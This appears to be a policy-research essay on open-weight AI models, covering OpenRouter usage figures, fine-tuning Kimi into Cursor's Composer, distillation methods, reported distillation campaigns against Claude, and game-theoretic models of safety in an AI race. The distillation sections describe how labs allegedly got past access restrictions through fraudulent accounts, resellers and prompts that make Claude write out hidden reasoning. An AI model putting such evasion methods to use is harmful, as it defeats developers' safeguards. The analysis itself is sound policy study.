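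Nvidia has a different reason to favour open models, because it sells the chips that most of them run on. Anyone who downloads a large model needs hardware, and money saved on model fees can go towards buying it. Nvidia also publishes its own Nemotron models. La Nación reports that in July 2026 it opposed restrictions on Chinese open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were raising concerns about those models with regulators. Closed developers buy Nvidia's chips too, so Nvidia gains from open models only if they increase total demand for its chips. But its profits don't depend on having the best model, so a payoff based on the distance from the best rival doesn't describe its incentives well.

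Alderson sees Chinese developers generally tightening their licences, with DeepSeek as an exception that became more permissive. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 required companies with over 100 million monthly users, or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Half a year later, stricter terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro let Moonshot ask large hosts for a share of what they earn from the model.

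If Moonshot got enough chips to serve all its customers, or overtook the leading American developers, it would have less reason to release the weights of its next model. The weights it has already released would remain available, but they would soon fall behind the frontier.

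## Do released weights put capable AI in the hands of more developers?

Releasing weights could spread AI in three ways: more people could use the model, more companies could adapt it for their own products, and more organisations could become able to train a frontier model themselves. The worry that open release will bring more developers into the race is about the last of these, but most published figures measure use. A Chinese open model could gain a million users without increasing the number of developers able to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI.

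### What it takes to run a large model

A computer running Kimi K3 has to hold all 1.56 terabytes of the model's weights in the fast memory of its AI chips, with room left for the text the model is working on. The chipmaker AMD (2026) tested the model on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, or about 2.3 terabytes together, enough for one copy. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for a service with many customers.

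Few users need to own any of this, because they can pay a hosting company by the token. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that more than 40 companies were offering DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter around the start of December 2026. OpenRouter is an online marketplace where software developers can switch between models from many companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that it served over five million developers by December 2025.

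### How widely people use open models

In May 2026, OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and top Chinese laboratories about equally, measured in tokens, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese models tripled. Starting from equal use, that would give the Chinese models about 64% of the combined total. Because use of the American models also grew, customers leaving them does not fully explain the Chinese gain.

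By mid-July, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 58% of the tokens used by American companies on the platform, so Chinese customers don't explain the ranking. A year earlier, that share was under 10%, according to an estimate in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

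Chinese models kept their lead on OpenRouter into the autumn. In one week of October, they received about 48% of requests, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026) reports that they processed 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week ending 22 November.

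OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. A company that uses only Claude or GPT usually buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so its usage doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures. TBPN Digest (2026), a technology newsletter, put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at 1 to 2% in February. A blog post, *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage*, quotes a Chinese official's figure of more than 140 trillion tokens a day for China alone in March. Even by November, OpenRouter was handling only about a fifth of that, or about 30 trillion a day. Its figures are good evidence of what developers choose when switching is easy, but not of who leads the whole market.

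They also don't show how much of this use depends on the weights being public. Many of the Chinese models are cheap, and some customers would buy them from DeepSeek or Moonshot even if the weights were secret. But The Economist reports that many companies began experimenting with open models after the American government tried to withhold Claude Fable from everyone except American citizens, which left nobody able to use it for three weeks. Because the weights of open models are public, companies could get them from several hosts or run them themselves.

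Download counts are even harder to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones 723 million. The total, including European models, was six times as high as a year before. But every request for a model's files counts as a download, including repeated requests by automated software tests. A company that downloads a model once and then serves it to millions of people adds only one download to the count.

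About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By late May, a Qwen model with two billion parameters had 207 million downloads, while DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded of the very large models, had 25 million. Most downloads are therefore weak evidence about access to models near the frontier.

In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were used in working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common difficulty was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27% named, while 18% had trouble with fine-tuning and 17% found the models not good enough. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among scientific papers using a single family of language models, 22% used Qwen, a Chinese open family, and 0.7% used OpenAI's gpt-oss.

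### Adapting a model for a product

LoRA is the cheapest common way to adapt a large model. It leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The GPU rental company Spheron estimates that this takes about 50% more memory than running the model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it takes about four times as much memory as running the model because the computer has to keep track of how to adjust each weight. Spheron estimates that running Kimi K3 takes about 6 terabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Full fine-tuning would then need about 24 terabytes, the memory of some 85 MI355X chips, which a well-funded start-up could rent.

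Developers who publish an adapted model on Hugging Face can name the model they started from. Using this record, Lambert and Brand report that Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new adaptations in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, and that nearly all of that 70% was Qwen. They count any adaptation with more than five downloads, so many may be hobby projects. The record also omits models that companies adapt privately.

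Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, is a well-documented commercial case. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2. After reports that Cursor had built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Moonshot confirmed this and congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks, under a commercial agreement.

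Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages of training. Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, on a large body of data that was mostly computer code. Then it used reinforcement learning. The model attempted programming tasks in a close imitation of Cursor's product, each attempt received a score, and training made the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning takes much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning on ready-made examples, because the model has to finish each attempt, which can take hundreds of actions, before it can learn from the result.

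Cursor then made Composer 2.5 by training the same Kimi model further. It scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 59.2% for GPT-5.5 and, for Claude Opus 4.7, 61.6% at its default setting and 64.8% at its maximum, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. The benchmark probably favours Composer, because its tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers and Cursor trains Composer to work inside its own product. But Composer also came third on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. An open base model had let a newcomer come close to the frontier in coding, a valuable field.

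### Borrowing methods

Cursor also used methods that other developers had published. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train R1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Comparing attempts with each other saves memory because it removes the need for a second model to predict how well each attempt should do.

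Cursor left out the division by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose three attempts score 1 and a fourth works equally well but scores 0.98 because its code is slightly untidy. With the division, the fourth attempt's advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had failed completely and scored 0. Without the division, its advantage is −0.015 if it is untidy and −0.75 if it fails, so a failure counts fifty times as much as slight untidiness. Cursor drew on the work of other researchers, who had already published a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division.

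Moonshot has also borrowed from DeepSeek. AMD notes that Kimi K3 uses a version of multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to reduce the memory a model needs to process long texts.

A developer can publish its methods in papers without releasing its weights, or release its weights and keep its methods secret. Closed laboratories can read the papers too, and they have more computing power to apply the ideas. Published methods can therefore speed up the whole field without bringing followers any closer to the leaders.

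### Does this create more racers?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that most users of open weights lack the computing power to join the race. He objected when OpenAI planned to be open in 2016, because he expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak and might let anyone with a copy become their own frontier laboratory. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he says that he and other critics did not yet know how much would depend on computing power and training. He writes that people with an open model can now use it but not improve on it.

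Taken literally, that is too strong, because Cursor did improve Kimi K2.5 at programming, and it seems to have done more than make the model reliable. In Cursor's measurements during reinforcement learning, the model's average success rate per attempt rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeded. If training had only made the model choose more consistently among solutions it could already find, the second figure should have stayed roughly flat.

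Alexander's argument works better for a developer that wants to lead. Handy AI reports that 85% of the computing budget for Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing as Moonshot did. Even so, Composer 2.5 came close to the frontier only in programming.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the company was training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, rather than starting from open weights. The model would be much larger and use ten times the total computing. It would be trained in the Colossus 2 data centre, which has the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. On the same assumption about the 15%, the computing that went into Kimi K2.5 would be 1.5% of what the new model needs. Although a free base model can save a company much of the cost of a good specialised product,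 Kimi K2.5 would have saved Cursor little of the cost of a new frontier model.

A newer and larger open model, such as Kimi K3, would save a newcomer more and might also take it further. Cursor gave a small Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code beforehand also did better afterwards. Kimi may also have helped Cursor less directly, since Cursor already had a competitive model and experience of large-scale training when it announced its work with SpaceXAI. Open weights may therefore have helped to create one new frontier developer, but that developer still needed an enormous data centre.

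Other newcomers have also needed a lot of money. Reflection AI raised two billion dollars in October 2025 to become what it called America's open frontier laboratory, according to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*. Thinking Machines published Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026 (Tunguz, 2026). Such newcomers would support the claim that open release brings more developers into the race only if they could not have got as far without other companies' weights or methods. The size of Reflection's funding suggests that free weights are a poor substitute for computing power.

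Free models could even reduce the number of developers in the race, because a company that can adapt someone else's model has less reason to train its own. Many developers now depend on a few suppliers, above all Alibaba. The Economist reports that China's government is considering ways to control foreigners' access to its technology, which could include restricting downloads of open-weight models outside China. If it restricted them, few companies abroad could afford to train replacements.

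## How much does distillation help rivals catch up?

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. A developer can therefore learn from a rival's model without downloading it. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The arguments about racing concern developers who distill somebody else's model, and how much those developers gain depends partly on what the teacher's owner lets them see.

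### Copying the teacher's probabilities

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to copy the teacher's probabilities. Suppose both models have read "take this tablet with" and only three next words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| food | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The usual measure of how far apart the two columns are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

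KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) ÷ q(w)]

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible word. Water contributes 0.11, food 0.33 and milk −0.14, for a total of 0.30. Food contributes most because the student's probability for it is far below the teacher's. The total is zero only when the columns are identical.

Developers often combine this with the ordinary training loss, which depends on the word that actually came next in the text, as *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) describes:

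loss = α KL(p‖q) − (1 − α) ln q(actual next word)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the loss depends on the teacher rather than the text. Training computes this loss at every position and adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce it.

In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step. Developers then often use the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which swaps the two models' places in the formula. In the example, milk now contributes 0.55, and the other two words reduce the total to 0.35. This divergence mainly penalises the student for words that it is likely to write but the teacher is not.

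Distillation is efficient because a teacher model can correct every token the student writes, while reinforcement learning usually gives the student one score for a whole attempt (Hugging Face, *Distillation in 2026 (so far)*, 2026). Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models found that distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and produced better results. Many developers now use distillation to merge several specialist versions of their own model into one.

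### Learning from text alone

Both methods need the teacher's probabilities, but closed services mostly return text and don't reveal enough of the probabilities. A rival can still send such a service many questions, save the answers, throw out the bad ones and fine-tune its own model to predict the rest, token by token.

If the teacher completed the tablet sentence a thousand times, it would write "water" about 600 times and "food" about 300. Training on all thousand answers would push the student towards the same probabilities as before. But a single answer of "water" doesn't show that "food" is also reasonable, so the student learns the same kind of information from text more slowly and with more noise.

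A rival can also use a teacher model to write new training examples, supply step-by-step reasoning, clean existing data, and grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

A model's reasoning is especially valuable for distillation, and many closed developers hide it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

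### What an open-weight teacher adds

Anyone who has a teacher's weights can compute the full probabilities it assigns to any text, including text the student has written, and can read its reasoning. The teacher's developer can't block their account or limit how many questions they ask. The only limit is the cost of running the model, which is considerable for one the size of Kimi K3. Matching probabilities is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens, so a developer using an unrelated teacher may still prefer to train on the text it generates.

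American developers learn from Chinese open models through distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently but started the fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia stresses that this was legal.

The best model isn't necessarily the best teacher, meaning the model whose outputs are used to train another. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* gave the same 1.89 million questions to three open models, kept only verified answers, and found that the choice of teacher still mattered. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, surprising model often works best. He suggests that open models may be easier to distill from.

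An open model can also pass on skills it gained from a closed model. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed skills from an American model, others can distill them from the Chinese model. They don't need fraudulent accounts, and the American developer never sees the requests.

### The accusations

Most public accusations of distillation allege that Chinese developers trained open models on the outputs of closed American ones. They began with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking OpenAI's service into revealing hidden reasoning. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was substantial evidence of distillation, according to China-US Focus. Just Security reports that a year later OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

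Anthropic published much more detail in February 2026. The company doesn't sell Claude in China, but it said three Chinese developers had used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had used request metadata to identify particular DeepSeek researchers, and that the metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

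Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House circulated a memo in April accusing mostly Chinese groups of such campaigns. In a letter on 10 June, Anthropic told the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, that operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The operators targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately comment, Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported.

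By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributing 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some of the methods Anthropic described are hard to block, such as buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, or secretly passing requests from a developer's own customers to Claude and keeping the answers.

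On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

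Fable 5 probably came out too late to have much effect on K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and the government restricted it on 12 June, two days after the Alibaba letter, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Nobody could use it for about three weeks, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers and even added some late in training, but it would have had to build most of K3 without them.

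On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies, repeated the claim about K3 and Fable, and called distillation the core of the companies' AI development. They inferred this last claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and gave no measurement of what the models gained.

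Parts of the advisory are also loosely drafted. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The list may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has open weights, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines.

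OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. In October The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm the claim, and that Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

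Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China later threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the distillation accusations as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's progress with open models.

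The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check their counts. But some of the evidence comes from China itself. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found firms and universities using American models to build training data for Qwen and other systems. Chinese developers almost certainly collect a lot of output from American models, but that doesn't show how much it improves their own.

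### What experiments have found

*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that trained the same small model, a Llama with three billion parameters, with and without a teacher. Before this training, the model got under 1% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3%, while training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%.

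The gain was much smaller on harder mathematics. Training on questions and answers alone brought the student to 11%, and training on reasoning from the three teachers brought it to between 12% and 16%. A student that starts near zero may also improve partly because it learns to work in steps and present an answer properly, which a more capable model can already do.

*DistillGuard* (2026) started with a better student, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that already solved 68.4% of a set of mathematics problems. After distillation from a Qwen model twice its size, it solved 67.8%. When the researchers trained the student on answers without the reasoning, it solved only 31.4%. Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore protect it better than limiting how many questions users can ask.

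DeepSeek provided a larger case of distillation when it released R1. It had fine-tuned several Qwen models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader mathematics test (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA), collected in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
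|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation into a much smaller model preserved most of R1's score on MATH but much less on AIME and GPQA. Epoch estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score severalfold, and a given MATH score a hundredfold or more. An estimate of distillation's benefit based on one test could therefore be badly wrong. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more broadly that a student model can match its teacher's main score and still lose other abilities.

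Distillation doesn't always reduce the total computing needed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained small language models with three teachers of different sizes and counted the computing needed to run the teacher as well as to train the student. Distillation needed less data, but in two of the three cases it used computing less efficiently than ordinary training.

A developer that buys answers from a closed service, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, doesn't have to run the teacher model itself, so it can use its own chips for other work. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that for a company that has money but is short of chips, this amounts to acquiring more computing power. An open-weight teacher helps less with this, because the developer has to run it or pay a host to do so.

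### How much of the catching up is due to distillation?

Epoch's best guess is that distilling from frontier models can reduce the computing needed for broad ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold, but it calls this estimate weakly supported. One piece of evidence is Ai2's Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect, because Ai2 also improved other parts of the training.

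The alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the campaigns Anthropic described in February. By comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data that a developer could have built through distillation. But the campaigns differed greatly in size. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the number of examples used to train its smaller distilled versions of R1, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model.

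Some practitioners think distillation matters much less than it did. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that training on another model's answers mainly gives the student model a start, and that the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. DeepSeek showed that this start is optional when it trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, though the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Developers can also pay human experts to write solutions for the student to learn from, as American companies do.

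But a closed model can help with reinforcement learning too. Anthropic says some campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of tasks for the student to practise on, and Lambert says finding good tasks is now often the hardest part. CNAS adds that China's industry for expert-written data is relatively undeveloped, which would make American models harder to replace. Chinese companies that lost access could still hire more experts, but this would take more time and money.

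Epoch AI has also looked for signs of copying in how companies divide their computing budgets. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, leaving more of its computing for final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so Epoch calls the result inconclusive.

Measuring this directly would require training the same large model with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody outside the companies has the data. Anthropic's new defences provided a rough indirect test, but the result was inconclusive. The company said early evidence showed a fall of 90% to 99% in the amount of data that distillers collected. If Chinese models had then fallen further behind, that would have suggested they depended on Claude. Instead, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been.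 But Moonshot had reportedly turned to OpenAI's models by then, so its progress doesn't show that it could have made it without distilling an American model.

### Can a student overtake its teacher?

In July 2026, during the debate over banning Chinese open models, Anthropic claimed that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but could not make them equal or better.

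A rough calculation suggests that distillation could plausibly cut a follower's lag almost in half. Suppose the computing power used to train the best models, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then be a year behind. If distillation cut the computing power it needed to a third, the lag would fall to a little over six months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

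The agreement proves little, because the growth rate and the threefold saving are both assumptions, and smuggled chips or good engineering could explain the same number of months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another American think tank, also warns that we can't tell from benchmark scores how much of China's progress is its own and how much comes from distillation.

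Pure imitation does not push a student model past its teacher, because the KL divergence is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. But developers can choose which of the teacher's outputs to train on. If a teacher solves a type of problem in 60% of its attempts, a developer can collect ten attempts at each problem and keep only the correct ones. A student trained on those may succeed more often than the teacher. It can also learn programming from one teacher and mathematics from another, and then improve through reinforcement learning.

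A version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes this largely to distillation from Opus. Anthropic had Opus's weights and plenty of computing power, so a Chinese developer working through fraudulent accounts would find this much harder. Lambert thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the American frontier in this way, but he rejects the idea that relying on distillation rules it out.

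Followers' tenfold shortage of computing is therefore a better reason to expect them to stay behind than their use of distillation. Distillation spares a follower some of the work of catching up, which leaves it more computing for research that could take it past the leader. The leader can respond by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers, so that rivals have to learn from a weaker one.

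## What happens to safety in a race when the leader's gap shrinks?

Published weights and distillation can bring followers closer to the leader. Many people worry that a leader with a rival close behind will take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turned this worry into a mathematical model. The model also supports the hope that a close race is tolerable if losing it matters less.

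### Gap divided by enmity

Several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If enmity is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

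Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will therefore want to overtake if

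s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the runner-up:

leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the same formula when they restate the model.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it chose 0.7, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better for the runner-up than the 0.35 it would get if the leader won. At 0.6, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake.

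| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 40% |

Halving the leader's gap raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, and halving enmity as well brings it back to 40%. Critics of open release expect something like the first case, and people who think free models lower the stakes expect something like the second. The risk depends only on the ratio of the gap to enmity, so a release makes the leader less safe if it shrinks the gap by a larger proportion than it shrinks enmity. But a leader that is far enough ahead can lose some of its lead without becoming less safe. With enmity of 0.5, its gap could fall from 1 to 0.5 and it would still choose complete safety.

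The gap has the same units as safety. If complete safety took ten months of extra work, a gap of 0.3 would be a lead of three months. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, so we can't convert the measured lag of open-weight models into a gap for the formula.

The relevant gap is the one between the leader and the runner-up. In October 2026 the runner-up on one general index was Moonshot, an open developer, so an open developer can put pressure on the leader directly. When the runner-up is another closed company, an open release narrows the gap only if that company learns more from it than the leader does.

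### Whose stakes have to fall?

The calculation uses the runner-up's enmity, not the leader's, because the leader is only trying to avoid tempting its rival. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the same reasoning works if enmity differs between teams. Suppose the runner-up is 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.5, and a third team is 0.4 behind with enmity of 1. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 without tempting the runner-up, but only 0.4 without tempting the third team, so it has to choose 0.4. A hostile state could therefore limit the leader's safety level more than a commercial rival that is closer behind.

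Lower profits don't necessarily mean lower enmity either. Suppose a company would get 100 from winning, 50 from a rival's victory and 0 from a disaster. Its enmity is (100 − 50) ÷ 100, or 0.5. If free models cut the value of winning to 80 but the loser still got 50, enmity would fall to 30 ÷ 80, or about 0.38. But if free models cut both values by a fifth, to 80 and 40, enmity would still be 0.5 and the company would take the same risks as before. To make up for a halved gap, the value of winning would have to fall by a third, to about 67, while the loser still got 50.

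Bova and colleagues study a more deliberate way to reduce enmity, a "windfall clause" under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losers then get something they value even when a rival wins. If companies valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a promise to donate half would halve their enmity. If they valued donations at 80% of their own profits, they would have to promise about 56% for the same effect. The clause works by reducing how much better winning is than losing, and a free model would have to do the same to reduce enmity. Later sections cover whether free models do this for companies and states.

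### Knowledge and extra teams

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. Their model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety, but when µ is low, cutting corners can easily decide who wins.

When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses the safety level µ ÷ (*en*), capped at 1. Cutting safety slightly makes a team slightly more likely to win, but it also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and the formula gives the level at which these two effects balance. When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1, so weaker teams take larger risks.

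The table gives the average chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows its rival is level with it also knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether the cut would make any difference. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, as it is here when enmity is 0.5. Other models, in which rivals misjudge each other's capability, treat information differently.

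More teams make the race more dangerous in this table. When everyone knows all the capabilities, this happens only because extra teams tend to reduce the gap at the top. The average gap between the best two teams is µ ÷ (*n* + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. A newcomer that stays in fifth place therefore has no effect on the leader's safety. If open weights create many small developers but no new contender for first or second place, the extra developers do not make the race more dangerous in this model.

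Extra teams can even lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

### When the follower gambles

A wider gap never makes the leader less safe in the Armstrong model. But the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a wider gap can be either safer or more dangerous.

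In one model, two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Each has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may move up a level after each period. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Stronger versions are more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the top level can deploy the technology without any danger.

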